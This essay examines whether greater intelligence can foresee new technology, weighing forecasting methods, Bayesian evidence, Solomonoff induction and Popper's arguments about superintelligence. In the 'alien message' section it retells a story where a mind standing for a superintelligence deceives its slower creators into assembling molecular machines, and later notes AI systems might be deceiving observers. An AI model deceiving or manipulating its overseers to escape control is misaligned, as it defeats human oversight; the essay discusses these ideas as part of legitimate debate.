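# Can Greater Intelligence Foresee New Technology, and What Follows for the Power of Advanced AI

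## The question and the terms it needs

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies people will be able to build, when, and with what effects. It has become part of an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people expect a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to foresee inventions that no human can and use that foresight to reshape the world. Others think that no mind, however intelligent, can see very far ahead, and expect AI to change the world less and more slowly.

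Nuclear energy gives the dispute a concrete form. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists would probably never control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent. Physicists already knew that atomic nuclei held a great deal of energy, and they had known since 1932 of the neutron, a particle with no charge that can slip into a nucleus. They did not know that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Nobody established that until the end of 1938. Could a much better mind, given only the physics of 1933, have worked out that nuclear power and nuclear bombs were possible? (The physicist Leo Szilard got part of the way that same autumn.)

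Whether a better mind can foresee a technology is a separate question from whether foreseeing it confers power, though people often conflate the two when arguing about superintelligence. Someone certain in 1933 that an atomic bomb would work would still have needed uranium, industrial plants to process it, several years and a government willing to pay.

### From intelligence to power

The argument that joins them is short. Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings in the way one intends.

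1. Power needs plans: to get an intended result, one must choose actions that lead to it.
2. Plans need predictions: to choose such actions, one must foresee what they will do.
3. Greater intelligence improves predictions, even in data-poor situations, where there are few or no past cases of the same kind to learn from.
4. So greater intelligence brings greater power.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to reject outright but easy to overstate, because a person who can try something, watch what happens and correct course needs to predict only as far as the next correction. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for some writers. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, adopts a definition on which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from as few observations as possible, which of its actions will bring the most reward. On that definition,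 a more intelligent agent predicts better, but how much better any real agent could get, and on which subjects, remains open.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a preferred outcome. They say the two can't be cleanly separated in practice, because good prediction often requires experiments, and running an experiment means making plans and getting equipment. This complicates premise 3, because if better predictions depend on better experiments, a mind needs some power before it can have the foresight that is supposed to give it power.

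The argument also assumes, without saying so, that planners are limited by their ability to predict rather than by materials, time or other people's cooperation. Its first two premises state what power requires, but having more of one requirement does not help much if another is missing. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend looking for unstated assumptions like this, since experts who leave them unstated tend to argue past each other. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a reason to doubt this one. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very smart, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. He allows that intelligence can substitute for some resources, for instance through better detectors, and that it might help a system acquire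 the rest faster.

Four positions on the argument recur in the debate.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all three premises and the conclusion. A second position, associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, accepts that plans need predictions but denies premise 3 for knowledge that does not exist yet, arguing that anyone who could predict the full content of a discovery would already have made it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They deny premise 3 for subjects such as geopolitics, where they think trained people already forecast about as well as anyone could. They also dispute that the conclusion follows, arguing that humans owe their power more to tools and accumulated knowledge than to raw intelligence, and that society can keep a very capable AI system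 from acquiring much power of its own.

According to Nielsen, premise 3 holds in fields where scientists already have a very accurate theory to reason from, but fails in fields where contingent facts dominate. Contingent facts depend on history and someone has to observe them, like which molecules human bodies happen to use.

### Three ways to make a forecast

How far premise 3 applies depends on what information a forecaster has. Base-rate forecasting, or the outside view, means predicting from how often similar things happened before. In a McKinsey Quarterly article, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled asking a colleague how other teams had fared with projects like the one they were both working on. The colleague estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman explains that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too improbable to anticipate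 one by one, but that the chance of something going wrong in a big project is high. A count of past cases includes failures of all these kinds, so the forecaster doesn't have to list them.

The outside view works well for familiar, repeated tasks, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before the deadline. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on that answer alone.

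Trend forecasting extends a measured series into the future. The standard example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and his co-authors call it a highly successful "non-causal model", since a forecaster can extend the line without understanding what drives it. That makes a trend hard to test before it breaks. They propose asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law does well on this test, at least while technological civilization and perhaps free markets endure. The economist Robin Hanson treats the growth of the brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series from which to date the next great transformation. His model does worse, because the industrial revolution could plausibly have come much earlier or later than it did.

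Mechanism-based forecasting, or the inside view, starts from a model of how the thing being forecast works. A physicist can use the masses, charges and energies in an arrangement to calculate what it will do, even if nobody has put that arrangement together before. For example, conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including those nobody has designed yet.

In 1933, someone forecasting nuclear power had no earlier power stations to count and no series of reactor outputs to extend, only measurements of nuclei and some theory connecting them. Data-poor situations generally lack the past cases needed for a base rate and the series needed for a trend, so a forecaster who wants to say anything specific has to reason from mechanism.

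Hanson disputes even this. In a mailing-list exchange about when AI would arrive, Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons do not need close similarity, and he proposed a reference class of all the times someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can look up the members of that class, so whoever compiles it will remember the successful predictions or the failed ones, depending on which they want to find.

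Hanson is right that one can always find a reference class by making it broad enough, and such a class may be a useful check on confidence. But it gives the same estimate for a nuclear reactor as for a perpetual motion machine, and a planner deciding what to build needs to distinguish them. Reasoning from mechanism can do that, but there may be no past results to reveal a flaw in the model. For example, Rutherford understood nuclei as well as anyone alive, but his model in 1933 did not include fission.

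### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future, usually with a probability, that events can later show to be right or wrong. One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was any good, so forecasting tournaments average scores over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

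If an event's true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70%. The event happens seven times in ten, for a score of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. It doesn't happen the other three times, for a score of 0.7², or 0.49. The average score is 0.21. A worse forecaster who says 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.22.

*Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations* gives the general rule behind these numbers. For an event with true chance *q* and a forecast *p*, it comes to

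$$\text{expected score} = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The second term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters score best on average by reporting their honest probabilities. Not every scoring scheme has this property. Suppose a tournament scored each forecaster by the probability he had given to whatever happened. On the 70% event, an honest forecaster would average 0.58, while one who claimed to be certain it would happen would average 0.70. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem in training AI systems to predict. They favor a logarithmic score, which also avoids it.

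The first term, 0.21 in the example, is irreducible error, the part of forecasting error that no forecaster could remove with obtainable information. It makes real differences in skill look tiny. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 on this event, only 0.04 worse than a perfect forecaster. The forecaster at 60% is ten percentage points off but scores only 0.01 worse. Yet that error can reverse a decision. If a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens is offered at 65 cents, the forecaster at 70% buys and gains five cents on average, while the one at 60% sells and loses five.

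Luck also makes the difference harder to see. When the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten, the worse forecaster gets the better score. It would take roughly 340 independent questions like this one for the expected gap between the two forecasters to reach twice its standard error, so a tournament with a hundred could easily rank them in the wrong order.

A small gap in scores can mean that two forecasters are about equally skilled, or that the questions are so noisy that skill barely affects the scores. Average scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because that would require knowing the true probabilities, which nobody observes. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, even when analysts split scores into components, the sizes of the components and the differences between them are often hard to interpret.

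Calibration is one such component. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. This is useful, but a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If half of a hundred questions have a true chance of 90% and the other half 10%, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while one who can tell the two kinds apart and gives each its true chance scores a better 0.09.

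The same arithmetic shows that irreducible error depends on what information counts as available. If a subtle sign that forecasters have overlooked divides the earlier events with a 70% chance into equal groups with chances of 95% and 45%, a forecaster who reads the sign correctly will have an average error of about 0.15, well below the 0.21 that seemed to be the floor. Sotala points to weather forecasting, which relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed the theory they needed to know what to look at. Yudkowsky and Soares think that minds with the same starting information tend towards the same predictions as they improve, which implies a floor for any given stock of information. This doesn't establish where the floor lies or how far above it people are now.

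### Possibility, timing and social effect

Foreseeing a technology can mean at least three things: knowing that it is possible, when it will arrive, or what society will do with it. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares take Szilard's story to show that someone can sometimes realize a technology is possible before others do, and so know that the world is set for "some sort of drastic change". "Some sort" is appropriately vague, because someone who knew in 1933 that a chain reaction could work could not have inferred from that alone that the first bombs would come in 1945, or that the following decades would pass without a nuclear war.

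Whether a technology is possible depends mostly on nature, and a good enough theory may answer that question. When it arrives also depends on who looks for it, what they can afford and whether a war makes the work urgent. Its social effects depend on how millions of people and institutions respond, which can take a long time to become clear even when the technology plainly works. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners had rebuilt their plants around it.

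Social effects are also hard to forecast because people hear the forecasts and react, whereas uranium behaves the same whatever anyone predicts. Nielsen asks what would have happened if someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would have been much less likely to build them, so the prediction would have made the catastrophe less likely.

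The kind of foresight a planner needs depends on the plan. A planner that knows a device will work, and has the means to build it, can partly choose when it gets built. If the plan is to reshape the world with the device, the planner also has to anticipate what everybody else will do.

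## The case that a strong mind can learn much from little data

Yudkowsky thinks science is limited more by how well scientists use their evidence than by how much they have. In his view they use only a tiny part of it, so a much better mind could learn far more from the same observations. Many people doubt that intelligence can make up for missing data, because science seems to advance when somebody collects more of it.

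### The alien message

He made the case in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People write down the changes as binary digits. After seven weeks and about 4.2 million bits, the changes stop.

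Researchers first notice that each group of 32 bits closely resembles the one before it, so the message is redundant. It also nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits in each cell. Cells resemble their neighbors along a row more than those along a column, which nobody would expect of an ordinary flat picture, everyone's first guess. After years of work, two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton, a program that updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. To catch theories that merely fit the data after the fact, people show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

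Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theories. The grid is consistent with small movements in the five-dimensional space, so physicists propose laws for them. A third grid, ten years after that, shows accelerations, and physicists have to make major revisions to those laws. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

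In the story, humanity is almost certainly living in a simulation on the senders' computer, and the senders think so slowly that three of their days last half a billion human years. People use the time to work out the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and trick one of them into mixing vials that came in the mail, whose contents assemble into molecular machines. The humans represent a superintelligence, and the senders represent real human beings.

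Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. In the passage people usually quote, he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. Three frames are the fewest from which anyone can measure an acceleration. He adds that the superintelligence might need only one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He does not claim that it would know the theory to be true, only that general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranking below Newton's mechanics.

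A story can't show that any of this would work, since its author decided that the senders' universe would have simple laws and that the physicists would find them. Even in the story, they have the laws wrong until they use the third grid to correct them, and they read the senders' physics papers before they build anything.

*Alien message contest solution* describes a small real-life version that a member of the forum LessWrong ran in 2022. The organizer posted an unexplained binary file and gave readers two weeks to work out what had produced it, which they did in two days. The file came from a program that kept a queue of numbers and repeatedly took some from the front, applied a simple formula and put the results at the back. The organizer took the quick solution as some evidence for the power of intelligence, but also thought the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer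 format, and the file contained the system's complete history, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements from a much larger system.

### Counting evidence in bits

How much evidence does a mind need before it can pick out the right hypothesis? Bayes' rule gives an exact answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

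The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the amount of evidence in bits. An observation that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false supplies two bits. A hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 2⁴⁰, or about one to a trillion, needs 40 bits to reach even odds. Twenty independent observations that each favor it four to one would supply them, and five more would raise the odds to about a thousand to one in its favor.

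Yudkowsky works through a similar case in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, with a lottery of about 131 million possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. A losing ticket would set off ten such boxes only once in a million tries, but there are so many tickets that more than a hundred losing ones would pass this test. Fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, would make a ticket that sets them all off a two-to-one favorite, and 17 would make it more than 99% certain to be the winner.

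Evidence this strong is ordinary. Xu points out in *Strong evidence is common* that when he tells a stranger his name, the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu rise from perhaps one in a million to at least twenty to one. Those two words provide about 24 bits of evidence, but only because the stranger already knows that people seldom lie about their names.

By this accounting, even small amounts of data look rich. A 640 by 480 webcam frame with 24 bits of color per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits, and 40 bits of evidence were enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one. But a bit in a file counts as evidence only if its value depends on which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky accepts this, and grants that no one can expect an additional bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability and that redundant or irrelevant bits eliminate none. He argues that this limit is still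 far above anything people achieve.

The physicist who blogs as titotal replies that real data contains far less information than its file size suggests. A 400-megapixel camera with the lens cap on gives no more information than a toy camera. Once a viewer has learned from twenty frames that an apple accelerates at a constant rate, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Settling the argument therefore requires asking which hypotheses a particular observation can distinguish, not just how large the file is.

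### Einstein's old evidence

Einstein is the best real example on Yudkowsky's side. When a journalist asked what he would do if observations of the 1919 eclipse contradicted general relativity, Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky defends this confidence with arithmetic. Picking the right answer out of 100 million possibilities takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the person calls it a hunch. So Einstein must have had enough evidence to find the equations when he first wrote them down. Yudkowsky argues that he probably had more than that minimum, because having exactly enough would be a strange coincidence. Einstein would then have had good reason to trust the equations before the eclipse was observed.

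An early commenter objected that Einstein may just have been lucky. Most theorists believe their theories, most are wrong, and people remember the one who was right. This kind of luck can make a theorist look better informed than he was, but only to a limited extent. If a thousand theorists each back a different guess, one of them can be right with about ten bits less evidence than a lone theorist would need. That leaves most of a 27-bit success unexplained, and Einstein succeeded more than once.

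According to *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein's evidence for his theory of gravity came mostly from other laws of physics. The only observation that seriously conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity was a small drift in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein also knew that Maxwell's equations for electricity and light contain a fixed speed, and that the mass that makes a body hard to push always equals the mass that gravity acts on. He inferred from facts like these what laws of physics tend to be like, then looked for a law of gravity that fit the pattern.

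Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with one correction for Mercury's orbit, another for clocks that run fast in airplanes and another for the bending of starlight, until somebody notices that a few simple equations cover all the patches. The physicists would insist, wrongly, that nobody could have found those equations without all the measurements. Yudkowsky thinks a science that wastes evidence looks like this to the people working in it.

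Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, also credits physical insight, and calls it a myth that Einstein reached the theory by following beautiful mathematics. But data did help Einstein correct a mistake, which Yudkowsky's account of his years of armchair reasoning leaves out. Einstein published the wrong field equations in 1913, and when he explained to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld in November 1915 why he had abandoned them, one of his reasons was that they gave the wrong figure for Mercury. Astronomers had had the Mercury data for decades. Yudkowsky does warn that armchair reasoning has often failed, and that history tends to record the names of people who got to the truth first.

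With that correction, the example still supports premise 3. Einstein had little data on his specific question, but he could draw on two centuries of physics. An AI system trained on much of what people have written would have even more to draw on, whereas the superintelligence with the webcam has only the frames.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff first described in 1964, to set an upper limit on what anyone could learn from the frames alone. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of observations. The method considers every possible program and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It eliminates every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far, then predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining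 programs' predictions.

Suppose the shortest program that prints the true observations is *k* bits long. (This length is their Kolmogorov complexity.) That program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ and never makes a mistake, so the probability that the method assigns to the whole true sequence can never fall below its weight:

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1 \ldots x_{n-1}) \ge 2^{-k}$$

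Whenever the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the product on the left at least halves. This can happen at most *k* times, however long the sequence runs. If a 1,000-bit program generates the world's data, the method will make at most 1,000 such errors in a trillion predictions. Solomonoff later proved a similar bound for worlds that involve chance. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the sum of the expected squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones cannot exceed the complexity of the true process.

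This guarantee is remarkable, but it is of little use for three frames. The program has to print the pixels, so it must encode the apple, the lighting, the camera and the camera's noise as well as the law of gravity. It could easily be millions of bits long. Three webcam frames contain about 22 million bits, so the bound would allow the method to make errors through a good part of them. The bound also covers only the prediction of the next bit, so it doesn't guarantee that the method will find the law of gravity.

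No computer can run Solomonoff induction, either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction program, a computer can generate a sequence that the program never learns to predict. At each step, the computer calculates the program's forecast of the next bit and writes down a bit to which the program gave a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, by contrast, learns to predict every sequence that a computer can generate.

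Real minds can only approximate Solomonoff induction. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, find that a close approximation still has a bounded total error, and that the extra error is small on average when each possible world is weighted by the probability the method initially assigns it. But in a world with a very low initial probability, an approximation can do much worse than the ideal.

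The weights are somewhat arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Defenders answer that different languages lead to the same predictions given enough data. Neth (2022) replies in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations do not always converge. Even if they did converge in the long run, that would not help a mind that has seen only three frames.

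### Could three frames suggest general relativity?

titotal set out in 2023 to show that the webcam claim is wrong or at least misleading. The essay takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would think Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames of the apple, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of the apple and one of some grass. That is a stronger claim than the one he made. titotal's reason for reading it this way is that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that they matter only if the observer has some grounds for believing them.

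Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but the force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a meter apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and titotal notes that a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. With no other disturbance, each apple would move about a nanometer toward the other in ten seconds, roughly a millionth of the width of a pixel. (The figure titotal gives is about ten times smaller, which would make the movement even harder to detect.) The webcam would show two apples falling side by side without visibly moving closer together, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction.

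Other explanations for the fall are simpler than Newton's. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires the observer to suppose that an object outside the picture is some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that uses neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. An observer who deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world that produced them.

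Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The relative size of the difference between them near a body of mass *M* and radius *r* is about

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this comes to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in a billion. An apple dropped in front of a camera that takes 30 frames a second falls about 2.2 centimeters between the first frame and the third. A billionth of that is less than the radius of a hydrogen atom, while a pixel might cover a millimeter or two. Even a perfect camera would hardly help, because the observer does not know the strength of gravity in advance and could put the tiny discrepancy down to a slightly heavier Earth.

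The frames therefore provide practically no evidence for either theory over the other, so the odds between them don't change. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, the odds favor Newton's theory by about a million to one, both before the first frame and after the third.

Several readers who replied to titotal defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same motion for the apple. The video therefore gives no reason to prefer Newton's, and the choice depends on which theory is simpler. One reader argued that Einstein's equations are quite short for a mind familiar with the geometry of curved spaces, and that people find Newton's theory simpler partly because of how they learn physics. The opposing view was that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that a constant downward acceleration takes fewer still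 and fits the video just as well. Einstein found his theory natural because of Maxwell's equations and special relativity, which an observer with three frames of video doesn't have.

In another exchange about bits, one reader guessed that a program stating general relativity or quantum theory would fit in a kilobyte, while an image can contain megabytes, so an ideal reasoner would have far more data than it needed. Someone replied that most of the program would have to describe how the laws produce these particular pixels through a planet, an apple and a camera. An ideal reasoner might then prefer more complicated laws if they made this connection shorter to describe. The disagreement was left unresolved because nobody in the exchange knew how long any of these programs would be.

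titotal's physics refutes the strong reading. It doesn't refute what Yudkowsky wrote, because a mind that ranks hypotheses by simplicity could have general relativity on its list before it has seen any apple at all. How much that is worth depends on the length of the list. A place among ten candidates would tell the mind which measurement to make next, but a place among a trillion would tell it very little. At least one of the readers who criticized titotal's reasoning declined to defend the three-frame claim and suspected that Yudkowsky had said more than his larger argument required. titotal, for his part, agrees that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without the experiments.

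### Having the information and computing the answer

Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power. With finite computing power, a mind can have enough information to determine an answer and still be unable to find it.

An encrypted message is the clearest example. Suppose someone encrypts an English text with a 256-bit key. English letters are predictable enough that each one carries roughly 3.2 bits less information than it could, so after about 80 letters only one key is likely to turn the message into readable English. The message then contains enough information to identify the key, but there are about 10⁷⁷ keys to try. A machine that tested 10³⁰ keys per second would need around 10⁴⁷ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

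*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a definition of information that depends on the observer's computing power. Its example is a strong pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Anyone with the seed can predict every bit, but the string looks completely random to an observer who lacks the seed and has only a realistic amount of computing time. The organizer of the LessWrong contest similarly noted that output from such a generator would have made the puzzle nearly impossible.

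Intelligence can still help with hard computations. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it, and a clever attack can sometimes replace an impossible search with a feasible one. Computation can also make up for missing data. Finzi and his co-authors give the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games from the rules alone, without studying human games. So thinking harder produces new knowledge in some fields. The bit-counting argument can't show which fields those are, because it ignores how much computation is needed.

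### Easy calls and hard calls

A forecaster can sometimes be confident that something will happen without being able to say exactly when. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly separate easy calls from hard calls in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. They count exact dates among the hard ones, since even Szilard could not have said when the first atomic bomb would be ready. They decline to say when dangerous AI will arrive, but hold that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal.

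The distinction is sound, and it answers the objection that a forecaster who can't give a date can't know anything. But it may not apply to AI. Critics on LessWrong have pointed out that where an endpoint is easier to predict than the path, there is usually a well-tested reason. Physicists have measured half-lives, and chemists know why a reaction settles into equilibrium. The critics have not seen a comparable argument that advanced AI will lead to much the same outcome however people build it. Such an argument would also have to show that this outcome is human extinction.

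They add that a theory good enough to predict an endpoint normally predicts something along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month. One reply was that long before the first airplane, people saw birds fly and guessed that human flight was possible, without predicting any of the steps. In the same way, the human brain shows that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be odd if evolution had reached the maximum. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares also need an argument about what a superintelligence would do before they can treat the outcome as an easy call.

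### Trends rest on theory too

In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that people who avoid such arguments and extrapolate from the past are still relying on theory. The essay is a dialogue about an investment fund that has paid every investor who withdrew after two years 144% of what they put in. The fund's spokesman says that the next investors will get the same, and calls this pure observation. His opponent replies that people have observed only the past payments, and that predicting future ones takes a theory about what produces them.

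The manager may be investing well, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme and paying old investors with new investors' money. Both theories predict the payments so far, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is about one to one, and the payments don't favor either theory. More years of the same payments would add little. Choosing between the theories requires other knowledge, such as how rare it is for anyone to earn a steady 20% a year and how common fraud is.

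Yudkowsky accepts simple extrapolation in some cases. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century, and he thinks it wise to expect the same value next year, because the electron has no known parts and no other knowledge seems to bear on the question. He would also accept the outside view where there is only one defensible reference class and the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. He objects to inferring that future superintelligences will be safe because AI systems so far have mostly behaved well. That record would look the same whether the systems were too weak to deceive anyone or were successfully deceiving everyone.

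One reviewer on LessWrong looked for people who had made this argument in 2024 and found none, so the spokesman may be easier to beat than any real opponent. The logical point still holds, and it applies to trends such as Moore's law, which forecasters can extend only by assuming that whatever drives them will continue. But this doesn't make every theory equally credible. The assumption behind Moore's law survived decades of chips that could have broken the trend, while a long chain of reasoning about a technology that nobody has built may never have been tested. Yudkowsky agrees that knowing when to trust the shorter argument is an art, but he doesn't explain it beyond advising people to argue about the case itself.

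## The case that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

The law of gravity held long before anyone knew it, so a good enough mind might have found it early. But forecasting technology requires predicting what people will come to know, and Popper argued that no mind can do this, however intelligent. If he was right, more intelligence may not help with the data-poor questions that matter most in the dispute about superintelligence.

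### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can predict its course. Marx, for example, expected capitalism to break down into socialism, and socialism to turn into communism. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as a book in 1957, Popper gave a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
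2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims to be such a science, fails.

*Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) supports the first step with the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen before their discovery. It illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who calculated that a growing population would soon outrun its food supply and starve. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he couldn't know what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

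The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing as it stands, since it would be a contradiction to know today what people will first know tomorrow. He also gave a logical argument, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To find out exactly what a piece of reasoning will conclude, a predictor has to go through that reasoning or something equivalent, and by the time it finishes, it has made the discovery. A shortcut only means that it makes the discovery sooner. Popper applied this argument to whole societies as well as to single minds.

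Why, then, can astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead? Popper's answer was that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An unconditional prediction needs a further ingredient:

$$\text{conditional prediction} + \text{statement that the conditions hold} = \text{unconditional prediction}$$

An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate where the Moon will go from a given position and speed. By observing its actual position and speed, the astronomer can then predict the date of the next eclipse. Over long periods, this method works only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, like the solar system, and human society is none of these. Popper did not think that trends could be used to predict society's future instead, because new knowledge can change the conditions that produce them.

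He did allow limited social forecasts. McDonough's example is an economist who knows the state of the American economy in January 2016 and predicts its growth over the next twelve months if Congress passes certain tax cuts. The argument rules out confident forecasts of whole epochs. Even its application to Marx is disputed, since Mises Wire reports that some of his defenders say he described tendencies and never called them inevitable.

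Popper also concluded that governments should fix one problem at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them, instead of planning a whole society around a forecast. This approach requires little foresight, as long as someone is still able to correct the mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this condition fails for superintelligence, because they expect the first serious mistake to kill everyone.

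### Inventing the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells a story of Popper's. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

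MacIntyre's argument covers only radically new concepts, so it doesn't rule out predicting some inventions. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines long before the first airplane, but MacIntyre answers that the concept was new without being radically new, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together. He also sets aside lucky guesses, since he is asking which predictions a person could have good grounds for.

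This reply saves the argument by narrowing what it covers. Much technology recombines familiar parts, and even the wheel may not have been radically new to people who had moved heavy stones on logs. Nuclear power also required no new concept after Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933. He could reason that if some element gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one, a large enough lump of it will release energy on a huge scale. In Popper's terms, this was a conditional prediction. Szilard couldn't yet state that the condition holds, because he didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would.

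MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. He imagines a computer program that predicts some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable, and MacIntyre concludes that nobody can ever write the program. That doesn't follow, because Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, and MacIntyre's program has to identify only some of the theorems. A computer could search through all proofs up to a certain length and list what they prove. Popper's point would then apply, since the computer would be proving the theorems itself. But a program could also assign well-calibrated probabilities without finding any proofs, much as a mathematician can sense that a problem is close to being solved.

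The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists three other reasons MacIntyre gives for thinking that human affairs are unpredictable. People try to outguess and deceive one another, and trivial accidents can have large effects. The third reason, which bears most directly on a superintelligence, is that people can't predict decisions they have not yet made. An observer might predict those decisions for them, but if his own actions will affect what they decide, he must first predict his own actions, which depend on decisions he has not yet made either. He can avoid this difficulty by not influencing what people decide, but not if he intends to reshape the world.

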